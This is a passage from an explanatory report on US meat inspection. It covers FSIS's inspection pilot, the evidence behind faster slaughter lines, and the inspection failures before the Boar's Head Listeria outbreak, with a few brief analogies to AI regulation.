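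In an anonymous GAO survey in 2001, 57 per cent of the pilot's inspectors and veterinarians said the redesigned system prompted by the lawsuit was better for safety, while 27 per cent preferred the original. GAO itself wanted Congress to change the law so that FSIS could stop inspecting every carcass and concentrate on the most serious risks.

### Eleven chicken plants, before and after

RTI returned to 11 of the chicken plants after they had switched and repeated the measurements over five to six weeks. GAO analysed the results plant by plant.

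| Measure | Better after the switch | About the same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible faeces | 4 plants | 7 | 0 |
| Signs of infection | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| *Salmonella* | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Feathers and similar defects | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Sorters did at least as well as inspectors on the two visible safety defects. *Salmonella*, which is invisible, became more common at nearly half the plants, though 9 of the 11 still met the national limit. FSIS had earlier published a more encouraging result, a fall in *Salmonella* from 6.1 to 5.5 per cent of samples across the seven plants with complete data.

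The results also depended on who did the measuring. RTI found that 3 of 11 plants met the limit for feathers. FSIS inspectors checked 10 of the same plants and found that all 10 met it. The inspectors' samples were larger and covered a longer period, which may explain some of the gap. FSIS officials agreed that the difference needed further investigation.

GAO objected mainly that the pilot had no control group. Most managers had installed new brushes, washes or antimicrobial rinses since the first round of measurements, so nobody could tell whether a change came from the sorters or the equipment. FSIS had not used a control group because it thought making some volunteers wait would be unfair. Two large plants offered to run half their lines under each system, which would have come close to a proper experiment. FSIS refused, saying two systems in one plant would be too difficult to maintain,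 and both plants withdrew. Australia, by contrast, had paired each of its three trial plants with a similar plant nearby that kept government inspectors.

GAO concluded that the data did not show the new system to be at least equal to the old one. The inspectors and veterinarians working in the plants were more positive. Of the 210 who answered the survey, 71 per cent thought the new system was at least as good for safety, and 24 per cent preferred the old one. Some said they could now oversee the whole line and had more time to examine samples. But 30 of them wrote that FSIS was not adequately enforcing the ban on visible faeces, especially since the inspector before the chiller could not see inside the bird.

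### FSIS's review of 2011 and GAO's reply

Ten years later, FSIS's *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP)* (2011) compared the 20 pilot chicken plants with 64 others of similar size, line speed and location, mostly using data from 2006 to 2010. Inspectors who were free to leave the line carried out an average of 14,136 checks at each pilot plant in 2010, compared with 8,724 at each comparison plant. Visible faecal contamination was about half as common at the pilot plants as at the comparison plants, and *Salmonella* was about 80 per cent as common. FSIS concluded that the new system would be at least as safe as the old one.

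In August 2013 GAO questioned how FSIS had reached that conclusion. The *Salmonella* figures came from a routine sampling programme that visited different plants each year, and FSIS officials could not say how many plants each year's figure covered. The pilot plants did significantly better from 2006 to 2008 but not in the last two years. FSIS had used data from two short periods, at the start and end of the pilot, to judge whether plants met the pilot's own standards. It had more than a decade of results, but they were on paper forms in the individual plants, and the agency considered them too laborious to compile.

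FSIS did not write an evaluation of the turkey plants, because five were too few to learn much from. In 2012, it nevertheless cited its experience with them when it proposed a similar system for all chicken and turkey plants.

The agency's administrator, Alfred Almanza, answered within weeks. In *Full Disclosure*, he wrote that the change would prevent at least 5,000 foodborne illnesses a year and that GAO had ignored the public health case. According to CIDRAP's *GAO*, the proposal had estimated "up to" 5,200, so he was presenting a figure near its upper limit as a minimum. He added that independent experts had found the study design valid about ten years earlier, a finding GAO had noted in a footnote. According to FSIS (2020), those experts reviewed documents that the agency gave them, long before the 2011 comparison existed.

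FSIS's 2011 review estimated that just under 8 birds in 10,000 had visible faeces when they reached the inspector before the chiller, who detected 9 in a million. On a line of 43,000 birds a shift, about 34 contaminated birds would arrive each shift, and the inspector would catch one every two or three shifts. FSIS told GAO that the two rates were not comparable because the inspectors had different and complementary roles. That is partly fair, since one inspector examines a few birds closely while the other watches thousands pass. Even so, the inspector in the position the court had required seems to have caught very little of this contamination, leaving the rest to the sorters and the later steps in the plant.

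### Hog plants and repeat violations

A May 2013 audit by the Inspector General of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), the department's internal watchdog, examined hog slaughter in fiscal years 2008 to 2011. In that period, FSIS wrote 44,128 noncompliance records, the forms on which inspectors document broken rules, at 616 plants. It suspended only 28 of those plants, according to the trade magazine Meat+Poultry. One South Carolina plant received 801 records, including 547 for repeat violations. Of those repeats, 14 were for faeces on a hog after the final trim.

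Auditors also visited 30 plants. According to the audit, as quoted in beSpacific's *Food Safety and Inspection Service*, inspectors at 8 of them did not always examine the internal organs as FSIS required, or did not act against plants that broke food safety rules. Since the pilot had only five hog plants, at least three of the eight were ordinary plants, so these failures also occurred where government inspectors still did the sorting.

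Still, three of the five hog plants in the pilot were among the ten hog plants with the most noncompliance records in the country. One of the three had the most of all, nearly 50 per cent more than the next plant. In 15 years, FSIS had never assessed whether the pilot had measurably improved food safety at each plant, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2013).

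FSIS largely agreed with the audit's 11 recommendations. According to Food Safety News' *Too Many Repeat Violators in Hog Slaughter, IG Report Says*, it promised that by January 2014 it would take stronger action against repeat violators and have a way to separate serious violations from minor ones. Until then, a record for a wrongly dated document carried the same weight as one for faeces on a carcass.

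The agency also promised a full evaluation of the hog pilot, which it finished in November 2014. It compared the five pilot plants with 21 others of similar size and speed.

| Measure | 5 pilot plants | 21 comparison plants |
|---|---|---|
| Checks away from the line, per plant, 2010 | 2,061 | 1,482 |
| Hogs rejected, per 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Carcass samples with *Salmonella*, 2010–2011 | 0.69% | 1.35% |
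| Samples with illegal chemical residues, 2012–2013 | 0.15% | 0.76% |

The apparently large difference in *Salmonella* could easily be due to chance because so few samples tested positive, and FSIS acknowledged that it was not statistically significant. The difference in residues is statistically significant, but it may be due more to what farmers gave their animals than to who sorted the carcasses.

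The evaluation's findings on rule violations partly support the Inspector General. From 2006 to 2010, the rate of health-related violations was 1.2 times higher in the pilot plants than in the comparison plants. By 2012 and 2013, it was slightly higher in the comparison plants. FSIS concluded that the pilot plants were performing as well as the others and saw "no reason to discontinue" the project. GAO accepted that FSIS had generally done what GAO had asked for in 2013.

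In early 2015, three current USDA inspectors and one retired one criticized the pilot in sworn statements. One wrote that the line had sped up from about 1,100 hogs an hour to 1,300, while the number of inspectors on it stayed at three. Joe Ferguson, an inspector for 23 years, wrote that he used to stop the line for bile, hair and toenails but could now stop it only for food safety problems, "and even then we get yelled at" (Food Safety News, *USDA Inspectors Condemn Hog Plant HIMP Model*). Another wrote that company employees could not adequately do the inspectors' work.

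The Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers, released the statements as part of a campaign to get the pork producer Hormel to leave the pilot. Hormel owned three of the five plants. Four witnesses chosen by a campaign cannot show how common these problems were, and the 2001 survey had found most inspectors in favour. But the statements describe whether inspectors with the legal power to stop a line felt free to use it, which FSIS's tables could not record. FSIS had said in November that results at the pilot plants were on par with those elsewhere, and that it would need a formal risk assessment before deciding whether to extend the system.

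### Why the results can mislead in either direction

Because plants volunteered, the pilot probably looked better than a national programme would. A manager who expected to do badly had little reason to sign up, and 5 of the first 16 chicken plants left after the initial measurements. The 11 that remained were 6 per cent of the country's chicken plants, and GAO estimated that FSIS would have needed 125 chosen at random to draw national conclusions. Most volunteers were also large plants, including 18 of the 20 in the chicken pilot, according to *Public Health Lessons from HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project* (Lange, 2007). Inspectors have more chances to find violations at a large plant because it processes more carcasses, so ranking plants by their raw number of violations, as the Inspector General did, puts large plants at a disadvantage.

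The short measuring periods could have skewed the results in either direction. *Salmonella* rises and falls with the seasons, and RTI sampled each plant for about six weeks at a time, never between January and April. A plant that RTI measured in a high-*Salmonella* season before the switch and a low one afterwards would seem to improve even if nothing had changed, and the reverse could make a good system look harmful. FSIS argued that seasonal differences evened out across all the plants. Experts GAO consulted wanted a full year of bacterial data from each plant.

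The pilot's results are hard to interpret mainly because it changed the inspectors' work as well as the company's. Records of faecal contamination rose sharply at several chicken plants after the switch, and one plant had 469 in ten months. FSIS pointed out that its inspectors now had more time to find violations and examined four times as many birds. That may well explain the increase at plants where the number of records less than doubled, but it does not readily explain the more than twentyfold increase at one plant.

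Dividing violations by the number of checks corrects for the extra checking, but it can make the pilot look better than it was. In the 2011 review, inspectors did about 2.8 times as many sanitation and HACCP checks at pilot plants and found health-related violations at a rate per check about 1.4 times lower, which together imply roughly twice as many violations per plant. Neither the count nor the rate measures how much contaminated meat left the plants. AI regulators would face the same difficulty if they brought in outside testers and reported failures went up, because the models might be getting worse or the testers might be finding more of their failures.

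Chicken plants could also choose where on the line to control faecal contamination. If a plant put that step after the inspector, the inspector could not cite the plant for a contaminated bird, because the plant had not yet had its chance to clean the bird. Five of the groups that GAO consulted in 2013 complained that this made violations harder to record. FSIS replied that its roving inspectors had more opportunities to find them.

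In August 2014, FSIS made a version of the system permanent for poultry without waiting for better evidence. It finished the hog evaluation three months later and introduced a permanent system for hogs in 2019.

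## Faster slaughter lines and the evidence on their safety

FSIS called the permanent version of the pilot the New Poultry Inspection System. It added the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System in 2019. Both systems are voluntary for plants, and in both, as in the pilot, company employees sort the carcasses before a government inspector judges them. By August 2025, 168 poultry plants and 18 hog plants had converted, according to the news outlet Investigate Midwest.

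The new systems put fewer inspectors on the line and let many plants run it faster. Both changes reduce the time an inspector can spend on each carcass.

### How many seconds an inspector has

On a chicken line in the new system, a single inspector must look at every bird. FSIS explains in *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) that it first wanted to allow 175 birds a minute, the top speed in the pilot. After public comments, it settled on 140 but let the 20 pilot plants continue at up to 175. In 2018 it began granting other plants waivers to run at up to 175 too. One of the older systems also allows 140 birds a minute, but with four inspectors.

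The traditional limit for hog slaughter is 1,106 hogs an hour with seven inspectors on the line. The new system has at most three inspectors, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *FSIS Rulemaking Process for the Proposed Rule* (2020).

The table converts these limits into seconds. The last column adds up the time of every inspector on the line, assuming the line runs at full speed and nobody looks away.

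| System | Line speed | Inspectors on the line | Seconds between carcasses | Inspector-seconds per carcass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, older system | 140 a minute | 4 | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| Chicken, new system | 140 a minute | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Chicken, new system with waiver | 175 a minute | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Turkey, new system | 55 a minute | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Hog, traditional | 1,106 an hour | 7 | 3.3 | 23 |
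| Hog, new system | 1,106 an hour | 3 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| Hog, new system, fastest trial plant | 1,450 an hour | 3 | 2.5 | 7.4 |

An inspector who has a third of a second per chicken cannot examine it thoroughly. FSIS argues that the inspector no longer needs to, because employees have already sorted, washed and trimmed the bird. The new system also keeps the pilot's second inspector, who examines a few birds closely. At Wayne-Sanderson Farms, a large poultry company, this inspector checks 10 birds an hour, or one in 840 at the standard speed and one in 1,050 at the faster speed.

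Hog inspectors each check part of the animal. Christopher Lopez, who worked for FSIS until April 2025, told Investigate Midwest that he had six to nine seconds to check a pig's head. In that time he had to find two lymph nodes, cut into each several times, and look into the nose and mouth. Jill Mauer, a longtime inspector at a Minnesota plant that uses the new system, said in a 2020 court declaration that inspectors there had about two seconds per pig.

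### The hog limit, from 2019 to 2026

In October 2019 FSIS abolished the limit of 1,106 hogs per hour for plants in the new system. Each plant could set its own speed as long as it maintained process control, meaning its procedures kept contamination within set limits over time. FSIS relied on its experience with the pilot and on a risk assessment, which concluded that moving inspectors off the line was unlikely to increase *Salmonella* on hogs.

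The first serious challenge was about worker injuries. When FSIS proposed the change in 2018, it compared injury rates at the five hog plants in the pilot with rates at 24 traditional plants and reported fewer injuries at the pilot plants. Sixteen members of Congress asked the Inspector General to examine how FSIS had handled the data.

The USDA Office of Inspector General found that only one of the 29 plants had injury figures for all ten years. Three of the traditional plants had figures for only one year. The data also did not show whether an injury happened on the slaughter line or elsewhere in the plant. FSIS had not disclosed these gaps in its proposal or said which statistical tests it used. The figures came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which warned on its website against drawing general conclusions from them.

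FSIS replied that the comparison had never been a basis for the rule, and that the auditors were making too much of a typing error and a missing web address. FSIS did make those two mistakes, but the missing years are more damaging because some plants had so few figures that one good or bad year could noticeably change the average.

The United Food and Commercial Workers, a union, had meanwhile sued. On 31 March 2021 a federal judge in Minnesota ruled that FSIS had acted arbitrarily, because it had invited comments on worker safety and then failed to consider them. By FSIS's account, the judge also considered it inconsistent for the agency to say it could not regulate worker safety while requiring plants, in the same rule, to attest every year that they monitored working conditions. The judge did not find that faster lines made pork less safe to eat. The limit of 1,106 returned on 30 June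 2021, but the rest of the 2019 rule, including the smaller number of inspectors, remained in force.

FSIS then offered plants temporary waivers in exchange for data. Six hog plants received them between March and August 2022, with maximum speeds ranging from 1,206 to 1,450 hogs an hour. In 2024 these plants slaughtered about 19 per cent of the country's market hogs. In March 2025 the Department of Agriculture announced that it would extend the waivers and immediately start writing a permanent rule.

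FSIS published two proposals in February 2026. The first would again remove the line speed limit for hog plants in the new system. The second would let all chicken plants in the new system run at 175 birds a minute and raise the turkey limit from 55 to 60. Inspectors could still slow a line if the plant lost process control or if they could not examine every carcass properly.

FSIS does not appear to have finalized either proposal. Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* reported in the first half of 2026 that rulemaking was still under way and that unions were prepared to sue over a final rule. Plants with waivers may keep running at the higher speeds until the rulemaking ends.

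### What the six hog plants showed about food safety

The trial plants tested chilled carcasses for *Salmonella* every week and sent FSIS the results. On average, 1.63 per cent of samples were positive, compared with 1.66 per cent in FSIS's national survey of 2010–2011. From this comparison, FSIS concluded that the plants could control contamination at higher speeds.

That survey was more than ten years old when the trial began, so it cannot show how common *Salmonella* was at slower plants in 2022. FSIS had no newer government figure because it had stopped sampling hog carcasses. If hog plants in general had become cleaner since 2011, the trial plants could have matched the old average and still been worse than their competitors. The choice of comparison also makes a large difference. In FSIS's own evaluation of the pilot, the five pilot plants had *Salmonella* in 0.69 per cent of samples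 in 2010–2011, less than half the trial plants' rate.

The trial probably also produced too few positive samples to detect a moderate change. If each plant tested one carcass a week until February 2025, the trial would have collected roughly 850 samples, about 14 of them positive. A true rate anywhere from 0.9 to 2.8 per cent would be consistent with that result, so contamination could have risen by half without the trial clearly showing it.

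FSIS also checked that each plant stayed within its own control limit, giving six positives in 55 samples as an example. That limit dates from 1996, and a plant with well over twice the trial plants' average contamination would still pass it 99 per cent of the time.

FSIS's other evidence is a comparison of noncompliance records from the six trial plants and from large plants under traditional inspection. The table gives the percentage of checks that found a violation.

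| What inspectors checked | Traditional plants, 2020–2021 | Trial plants, 2020–2021 | Traditional plants, 2022–2025 | Trial plants, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sanitation | 5.94 | 0.31 | 5.86 | 0.73 |
| Sanitation procedures | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Sanitation monitoring and corrections | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| HACCP verification | 1.20 | 0.58 | 1.79 | 0.12 |
| HACCP record-keeping | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
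| HACCP monitoring and corrections | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In the later period, the trial plants did better on four measures and worse on two. FSIS wrote that the faster plants often did better, except on record-keeping. It called the few differences between the two groups small and attributed them to the extra checks inspectors make in the new system.

The difference in general sanitation, however, is large. Inspectors at traditional plants found violations eight times as often in the later period and 19 times as often in the earlier one. It seems unlikely that running a line faster could make a plant that much cleaner. More likely, the two groups of plants differ in some other way, such as the age of their buildings or how inspectors do and record their checks. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of speed.

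FSIS could have compared the same six plants at higher and lower line speeds under the same inspection system. The plants had no speed limit in the first period, from May 2020 to June 2021, and had waivers in the second. From the end of June 2021 until their waivers began, the court's order limited them to 1,106 hogs an hour. FSIS left those months out of its tables.

### Who qualified, and what inspectors could see

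To join the hog trial, a plant needed at least 120 days in the new system without a food safety enforcement action, and no OSHA citation in the previous three years. FSIS reports that every hog plant in the new system met the food safety conditions, which weakens the objection that FSIS picked the cleanest plants from that group. But the plants still had to volunteer, and they knew that FSIS could withdraw a waiver if their results got worse. A permanent rule would remove that threat and end the requirement to send test results to FSIS, although plants would still have to test for microbes and inspectors could still slow the line.

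A low violation rate may also mean that inspectors are missing violations, which a faster line could cause. Mauer said in her declaration that she had seen employees try to sneak defective carcasses past her. Lopez told Investigate Midwest that plant workers sometimes made contamination "mysteriously disappear" after he had pointed it out, or mixed the carcass in with others. He also found it impossible to watch five sorters and inspect carcasses at the same time.

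Juanfra DeVillena, who heads food safety at Wayne-Sanderson, replied that his company's sorters could not hide defects even if they wanted to, because the second inspector can open a carcass and examine every surface. Lopez himself saw some advantages in the new system, since he could look at the product without stopping to sharpen knives. Paula Soldner of the inspectors' union visited several plants in the new system and noticed no glaring food safety problems, which she attributed to adequate staffing. She still thought two seconds per pig was far too short.

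These accounts come from a few people, several of whom have a stake in the dispute. FSIS could settle part of the dispute by having a second team re-examine a random sample of carcasses that the line inspector had passed at different line speeds. Its contractor did something similar in the chicken pilot.

### The study of 97 chicken plants

The evidence on chicken is better, because FSIS still runs its own *Salmonella* tests on it. The agency commissioned a study by Louis Anthony Cox, published in *Poultry Science* in 2021. According to FSIS, Cox analysed data from July 2018 to July 2019 for 97 plants in the new system, some of which had waivers to run faster than 140 birds a minute. He found no significant increase in *Salmonella* or in food safety violations at the faster plants.

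This is a much larger sample than six hog plants, and all the plants used the same inspection system. But a chicken plant could get a waiver only if it already met the *Salmonella* standard for whole carcasses, so any plant that failed the standard was in the slower group. Even if speed increased contamination, the faster plants might have looked no worse because they started out cleaner. A regulator would face the same problem if it let only the most careful AI developers release models faster, then took their good record as proof that speed was safe for all developers.

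When FSIS applied the waiver conditions to the 20 chicken plants from the pilot, which had been allowed to run at 175 birds per minute since 2014, two did not qualify. Several of the plants studied ran their lines at only 140 to 160, so the study provides less evidence about 175 than it would if every plant had run at that speed.

No independent study seems to have tested how line speed affects *Salmonella* in American plants. A convincing study would measure *Salmonella* in the same plants before and after they sped up, and ideally randomize which plants sped up first.

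In 2012, when FSIS was preparing the new poultry system, it wrote that faster lines were "predicted to result in higher [*Salmonella*] prevalence" on poultry carcasses if plants took no measures to compensate. The Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) quotes this prediction against the hog proposal, but it is weak evidence about pork because it came from a model of poultry slaughter.

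Under the waivers, a plant had to show that its new equipment or procedures would maintain or improve food safety at the higher speed. Cox's result may mean that such measures work. But FSIS now proposes to let every chicken plant in the new system run at 175 birds per minute without showing this first. It argues that the waiver plants have proved it can be done and that inspectors can slow a plant that loses control. The waiver plants' results are evidence that some plants can manage the higher speed, but not that a plant can do so without the equipment, staff or good record that the waivers required.

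### Process control without a fixed limit

FSIS argues that a single speed limit makes little sense when plants differ so much. A plant's equipment, the size and health of its animals and the space in its coolers already limit how fast its line can run. The agency holds, as it did in the pilot, that inspectors are more useful away from the line. It revoked no waivers during the hog trial.

The industry's case is mostly about cost. USDA (2026) presented the proposals as a way to lower food prices for families, and the Meat Institute's *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* says that companies will invest more once they have a permanent rule. FSIS estimates the net benefit of the hog rule at $253 million a year, with a range of $106 million to $408 million. Nearly all of that benefit would go first to the industry, and shoppers would gain only if companies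 passed the savings on. For the poultry rule, FSIS's middle estimate of the net benefit is $184 million a year.

The National Chicken Council, which represents chicken companies, told WLJ, a livestock newspaper, that machines do almost all the work in evisceration (removing the organs), the part of the process that runs faster. Tom Super, a senior official at the council, also argued that a company has no reason to run a line so fast that it damages its own product. That argument is persuasive for torn meat, but less so for *Salmonella*, because buyers can't see it.

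The Safe Food Coalition, a group of consumer and food safety organisations, objects that FSIS has never properly defined process control. Pork has no *Salmonella* limit, plants choose their own microbial tests, and FSIS has no comparable results for telling good plants from bad ones. The coalition expects inspectors to be pressured to approve a plant's controls whatever the test results. It also argues that hurried workers are more likely to puncture a gut and spread faeces over the meat, and that cuts to disease surveillance make a rise in illness more likely to go unnoticed. The union that won the 2021 case is a member, so the coalition also speaks for workers who would have to keep up with the faster lines.

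Two of its points are relatively weak. It cites a rise in pork's share of *Salmonella* illness from 9.3 to 11.7 per cent in a decade, but that could have happened because other foods improved, and most hog plants were not running faster lines. The complaint that FSIS did not publish the wording of the inspector's power to slow a line is wrong, because the proposal includes it. The objection about the missing limit is much stronger. An inspector who wants to slow a profitable line needs to be able to say what the plant has done wrong, and a fixed number of positive tests would make that easier than a general judgement that the plant has lost control.

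### Worker injuries depend more on staffing than on line speed

FSIS hired researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, to study injuries at plants with waivers. They looked mainly at musculoskeletal disorders, which are injuries to muscles, tendons and nerves, such as carpal tunnel syndrome.

The *Swine Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (2025) is based on visits to the six hog plants in the trial. Claims Journal (2025) reported that 46 per cent of the 574 workers evaluated were at high risk. According to FSIS, faster lines increased the risk at one plant and either reduced it or made no difference at the other five. The trade publication Pork Business, in *Pork Plant Line Speed Plan Provides Needed Certainty for U.S. Producers*, says that the study found no statistically significant link between speed and risk, but this overlooks the plant where faster lines increased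 the risk.

*Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study*, by the same team (Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues, 2025), covered 11 chicken plants with lines running at 140 to 175 birds a minute. AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists, reported that 81 per cent of the more than 1,000 workers studied were at increased risk, but that the risk was no higher at plants with faster lines.

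In both studies, the risk rose with the piece rate, the number of animal parts that one worker handles per minute. If ten people do one cut on a line that runs at 1,106 hogs an hour, each handles 1.8 hogs a minute. If the line speeds up to 1,450 and the plant adds no workers to that cut, each handles 2.4. With 13 people, the rate stays close to 1.8. Fast chicken plants in the study had more workers on each job, ran individual jobs more slowly, or both, so their piece rates were similar to those at slower plants.

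FSIS concludes that limiting line speed is not an effective way to prevent injuries. Julie Su, then acting Secretary of Labor, read the same results differently. She said in EHS Today's *Poultry, Swine Plants Need to Reduce Injuries Says Secretary Su* that faster lines increased the risk, but that plants could offset it with more workers and other measures. Her reading fits the piece-rate results better. A faster line means more work for each person unless the plant adds workers, and the proposals would not require plants to add them.

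The studies may also have made conditions look better than they usually are. Hog plants could take part only if they had gone three years without an OSHA citation. The researchers acknowledged a bias from not being able to examine workers who had quit because of pain. Debbie Berkowitz, a former OSHA chief of staff, told Investigate Midwest that she believed the plants had added workers because they knew researchers were watching. Carisa Harris-Adamson, who led the studies, shared the concern but said her team had regularly asked workers whether conditions were normal, and very few had reported any difference. Critics quoted by Bloomberg Government say the plants studied were fully staffed, unlike most plants.

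FSIS now says it has no authority over the safety of plant workers and no duty to consider it. It bases the second claim on *Seven County*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision about environmental reviews, which it argues overrides the Minnesota ruling. In March 2025 the agency stopped requiring plants with waivers to report data on worker safety, and its proposals would also end the annual attestation about working conditions. FSIS says injuries are OSHA's responsibility. But in 2015 OSHA turned down a petition for a rule on work speeds in meat and poultry plants, partly because it lacked the resources to write one.

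## Boar's Head: inspectors recorded violations and the plant kept running

The dispute over line speed is mostly about whether inspectors have time to notice problems. At the Boar's Head deli meat plant in Jarratt, Virginia, inspectors did notice them, and wrote 69 noncompliance records between August 2023 and the start of August 2024 for problems such as old meat on equipment, mould, insects and dripping ceilings. The plant kept running until health officials traced a deadly outbreak to its liverwurst.

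The outbreak made 61 people ill in 19 states. Sixty of them went to hospital and 10 died, according to FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025). Their median age was 78. The cause was *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that infects about 1,600 Americans a year and kills about 260. It grows at refrigerator temperatures, and people eat deli meat without cooking it, so a small amount at the plant can grow to a dangerous level by the time someone eats the meat.

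### A hazard the plan called unlikely

Boar's Head cooked its liverwurst in tanks of hot water, but cooked meat can pick up *Listeria* again before it is packaged. FSIS lets plants choose among three ways to prevent this. Alternative 1 requires treating the meat after cooking to kill the bacteria and using an ingredient or process that slows their growth. Alternative 2 requires only one of these. The Jarratt plant used Alternative 3, which relies on cleaning alone.

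The company's hazard analysis classed *Listeria* as "not reasonably likely to occur" because the cleaning programme would control it. The HACCP plan therefore had no critical control point for the bacterium that later killed 10 people. The plan was valid only if the plant was clean, so each record of dirty equipment was evidence against the plan. FSIS reached that conclusion in its *Revision of the NOTICE of SUSPENSION* (2024), after the contaminated liverwurst had reached shops.

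### From the 2022 warning to the closure

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 September to 4 October 2022 | Federal specialists find "major deficiencies" at the plant but decide that no follow-up visit is necessary |
| August 2023 to early August 2024 | Inspectors write 69 noncompliance records |
| May 2024 | The outbreak begins |
| 12 July 2024 | FSIS opens an investigation into illnesses linked to sliced deli meat |
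| 22 July | FSIS investigators arrive at the plant |
| 25 July | Maryland's health department confirms *Listeria* in an unopened package of liverwurst from a shop, and FSIS suspends the liverwurst line |
| 26 July | Boar's Head recalls its liverwurst and some other meats from the same line |
| 29 July | Genetic sequencing matches the liverwurst to the patients, a swab from inside the plant tests positive, and FSIS suspends every line |
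| 30 July | The company extends the recall to everything made at the plant since 10 May, more than 7 million pounds of meat |
| 13 September | Boar's Head closes the plant indefinitely |
| 21 November | The CDC declares the outbreak over |

Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, published the findings from 2022 in *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022*. He wrote that the specialists saw meat residue on equipment after the company had finished its own morning check. They also saw flaking rust directly above product, condensation over ready-to-eat meat, green mould and live beetles. The company's *Listeria* testing plan left out some of the surfaces that food touched. The specialists wrote that the building's defects "could pose imminent threat to product", and they put one area off limits for about an hour. Food Safety News (2024), quoting The New York Times,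 reported that the Department of Agriculture did not then impose stricter measures, which could have ranged from a warning letter to a suspension.

### What the inspectors wrote down

One of the first entries in FSIS's *Noncompliance Report* (2024) describes an inspection on the raw side of the plant in August 2023. The company's quality staff checked a department at 6:10 a.m. and released it for use. Five minutes later the inspector asked them to remove a pump's cover, found a heavy build-up of discoloured meat, and noted that the smell filled the department.

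In the entries from that autumn, the inspector usually tells a supervisor, employees clean the equipment again, and the inspector writes "No product was affected". On 14 August the inspector found bits of meat on a table and a bagging machine on Line 2 of the ready-to-eat packaging room, and employees recleaned both. On 18 September the inspector found residue on the tables and bagging machine of the same line, and employees cleaned them again.

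Condensation kept coming back for years. In May 2019, after an inspector wrote it up, the company said it would give workers flashlights to spot it near the ceiling, according to FSIS's *Memorandums of Interview* (inspectors' notes of their weekly meetings with managers). In August 2023 an employee wiped condensation off a doorframe with a sponge mop. On 26 July 2024, with federal investigators in the building and the liverwurst line already shut, condensation was dripping over hams. The next day an inspector saw a fan blowing leaking liquid into a hallway where uncovered hams were stored.

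In a risk evaluation that July, FSIS (2024) counted 35 noncompliance records from 1,048 checks over six months. On nine days, inspectors had found residue on equipment before production began. They had recorded black mould, flies around vats of pickling solution, and blood leaking onto a cooler floor.

Some of the most disgusting findings matter least for *Listeria*, because they came from rooms where the meat had not been cooked yet. Residue on packaging equipment and water dripping onto cooked ham were more dangerous. But the raw and ready-to-eat areas were not fully separate. The swab that tested positive came from a pallet jack, a hand-operated lifting truck, which moved through both. FSIS has said only that poor sanitation "may have contributed" to the outbreak, and nobody has published exactly how the bacteria reached the liverwurst.

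### Tests that missed the problem

Boar's Head swabbed its own surfaces for *Listeria* of any species. If a swab looked positive, the company cleaned the spot and swabbed it again without testing to identify the species. FSIS blacked out the results in the risk evaluation, and in its *Final Response for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2026) to Marler's firm, it still withheld company testing data as confidential business information. But the evaluation lists the company's testing among its reasons for a full investigation, which suggests that some results were worrying.

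FSIS tested the plant's finished products once a month, the most its routine programme allowed, and never detected the contamination. If 1 per cent of the products had carried *Listeria*, 12 random samples a year would have had only an 11 per cent chance of including a contaminated one. Even when investigators took 81 samples over two days in late July, all 20 product samples were negative, and the only positive sample came from a pallet jack.

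The plant may also have had time to prepare for tests. Inspectors' notes from 2019 show that they confirmed sample dates with managers in advance, apparently for the government's own tests. On 25 June, for example, they discussed a sample scheduled for 16 July. A plant needs some notice so that it can hold the product until the result arrives, but it does not need three weeks. The notes do not show that managers ordered extra cleaning before a test, and the practice of giving early notice may have changed by 2024.

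### State inspectors with federal powers

The inspectors at Jarratt worked for the Virginia Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services. Under the Talmadge-Aiken Act of 1962, FSIS can have state employees inspect federally regulated plants on its behalf. The arrangement was originally meant for rural or remote places. These employees take the same training as federal inspectors, apply the same rules and enter their findings in the same federal database. FSIS could therefore see the violations at Jarratt without waiting for Virginia to report them.

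An inspector in the plant could put a tag on meat, equipment or a room, and the company could not use it until the inspector removed the tag. FSIS's district office could withhold the mark of inspection, which stops a plant from selling meat, and could do so immediately for insanitary conditions or contaminated product. Federal rules also let it suspend a plant for repeated violations, after giving the company notice and a chance to respond. As a last resort, FSIS could seek to withdraw inspection permanently.

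Inspectors used the smaller powers. In October 2023, for example, one tagged two containers of waste meat mixed with rubbish. But FSIS took no formal enforcement action in the six months before the July 2024 evaluation, and it did not suspend the plant until Maryland found the contaminated liverwurst.

Neither the inspectors nor the district office has publicly explained why the plant kept running, but the documents suggest part of the reason. Employees corrected each violation on the spot, so each record looked like a solved problem. FSIS also runs a monthly algorithm to identify plants with high rates of health-related violations. Jarratt's rate from April to June 2024 was 1.47 per cent of checks, below the early-warning level of 2.49 per cent, so the algorithm did not flag the plant even though the outbreak was already under way.

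FSIS concluded in its review that inspectors should consider whether repeated violations amount to a failure of the whole system, and that they need the training and tools to do so. The Inspector General had criticised the agency's handling of repeat violators in hog plants 11 years before the outbreak. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it collected incident reports and closed each one when the developer fixed that fault.

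### What changed after the outbreak

FSIS announced several changes in the January 2025 review. Inspectors now check every ready-to-eat plant weekly for warning signs such as leaks, condensation, construction work and positive company tests. FSIS laboratories would test for all *Listeria* species, since finding a harmless one shows that the dangerous one could also live there. FSIS gave priority to in-depth assessments of plants that rely on cleaning alone, and promised that supervisors would return in person when an assessment found systemic problems. It also rewrote its agreements with the states.

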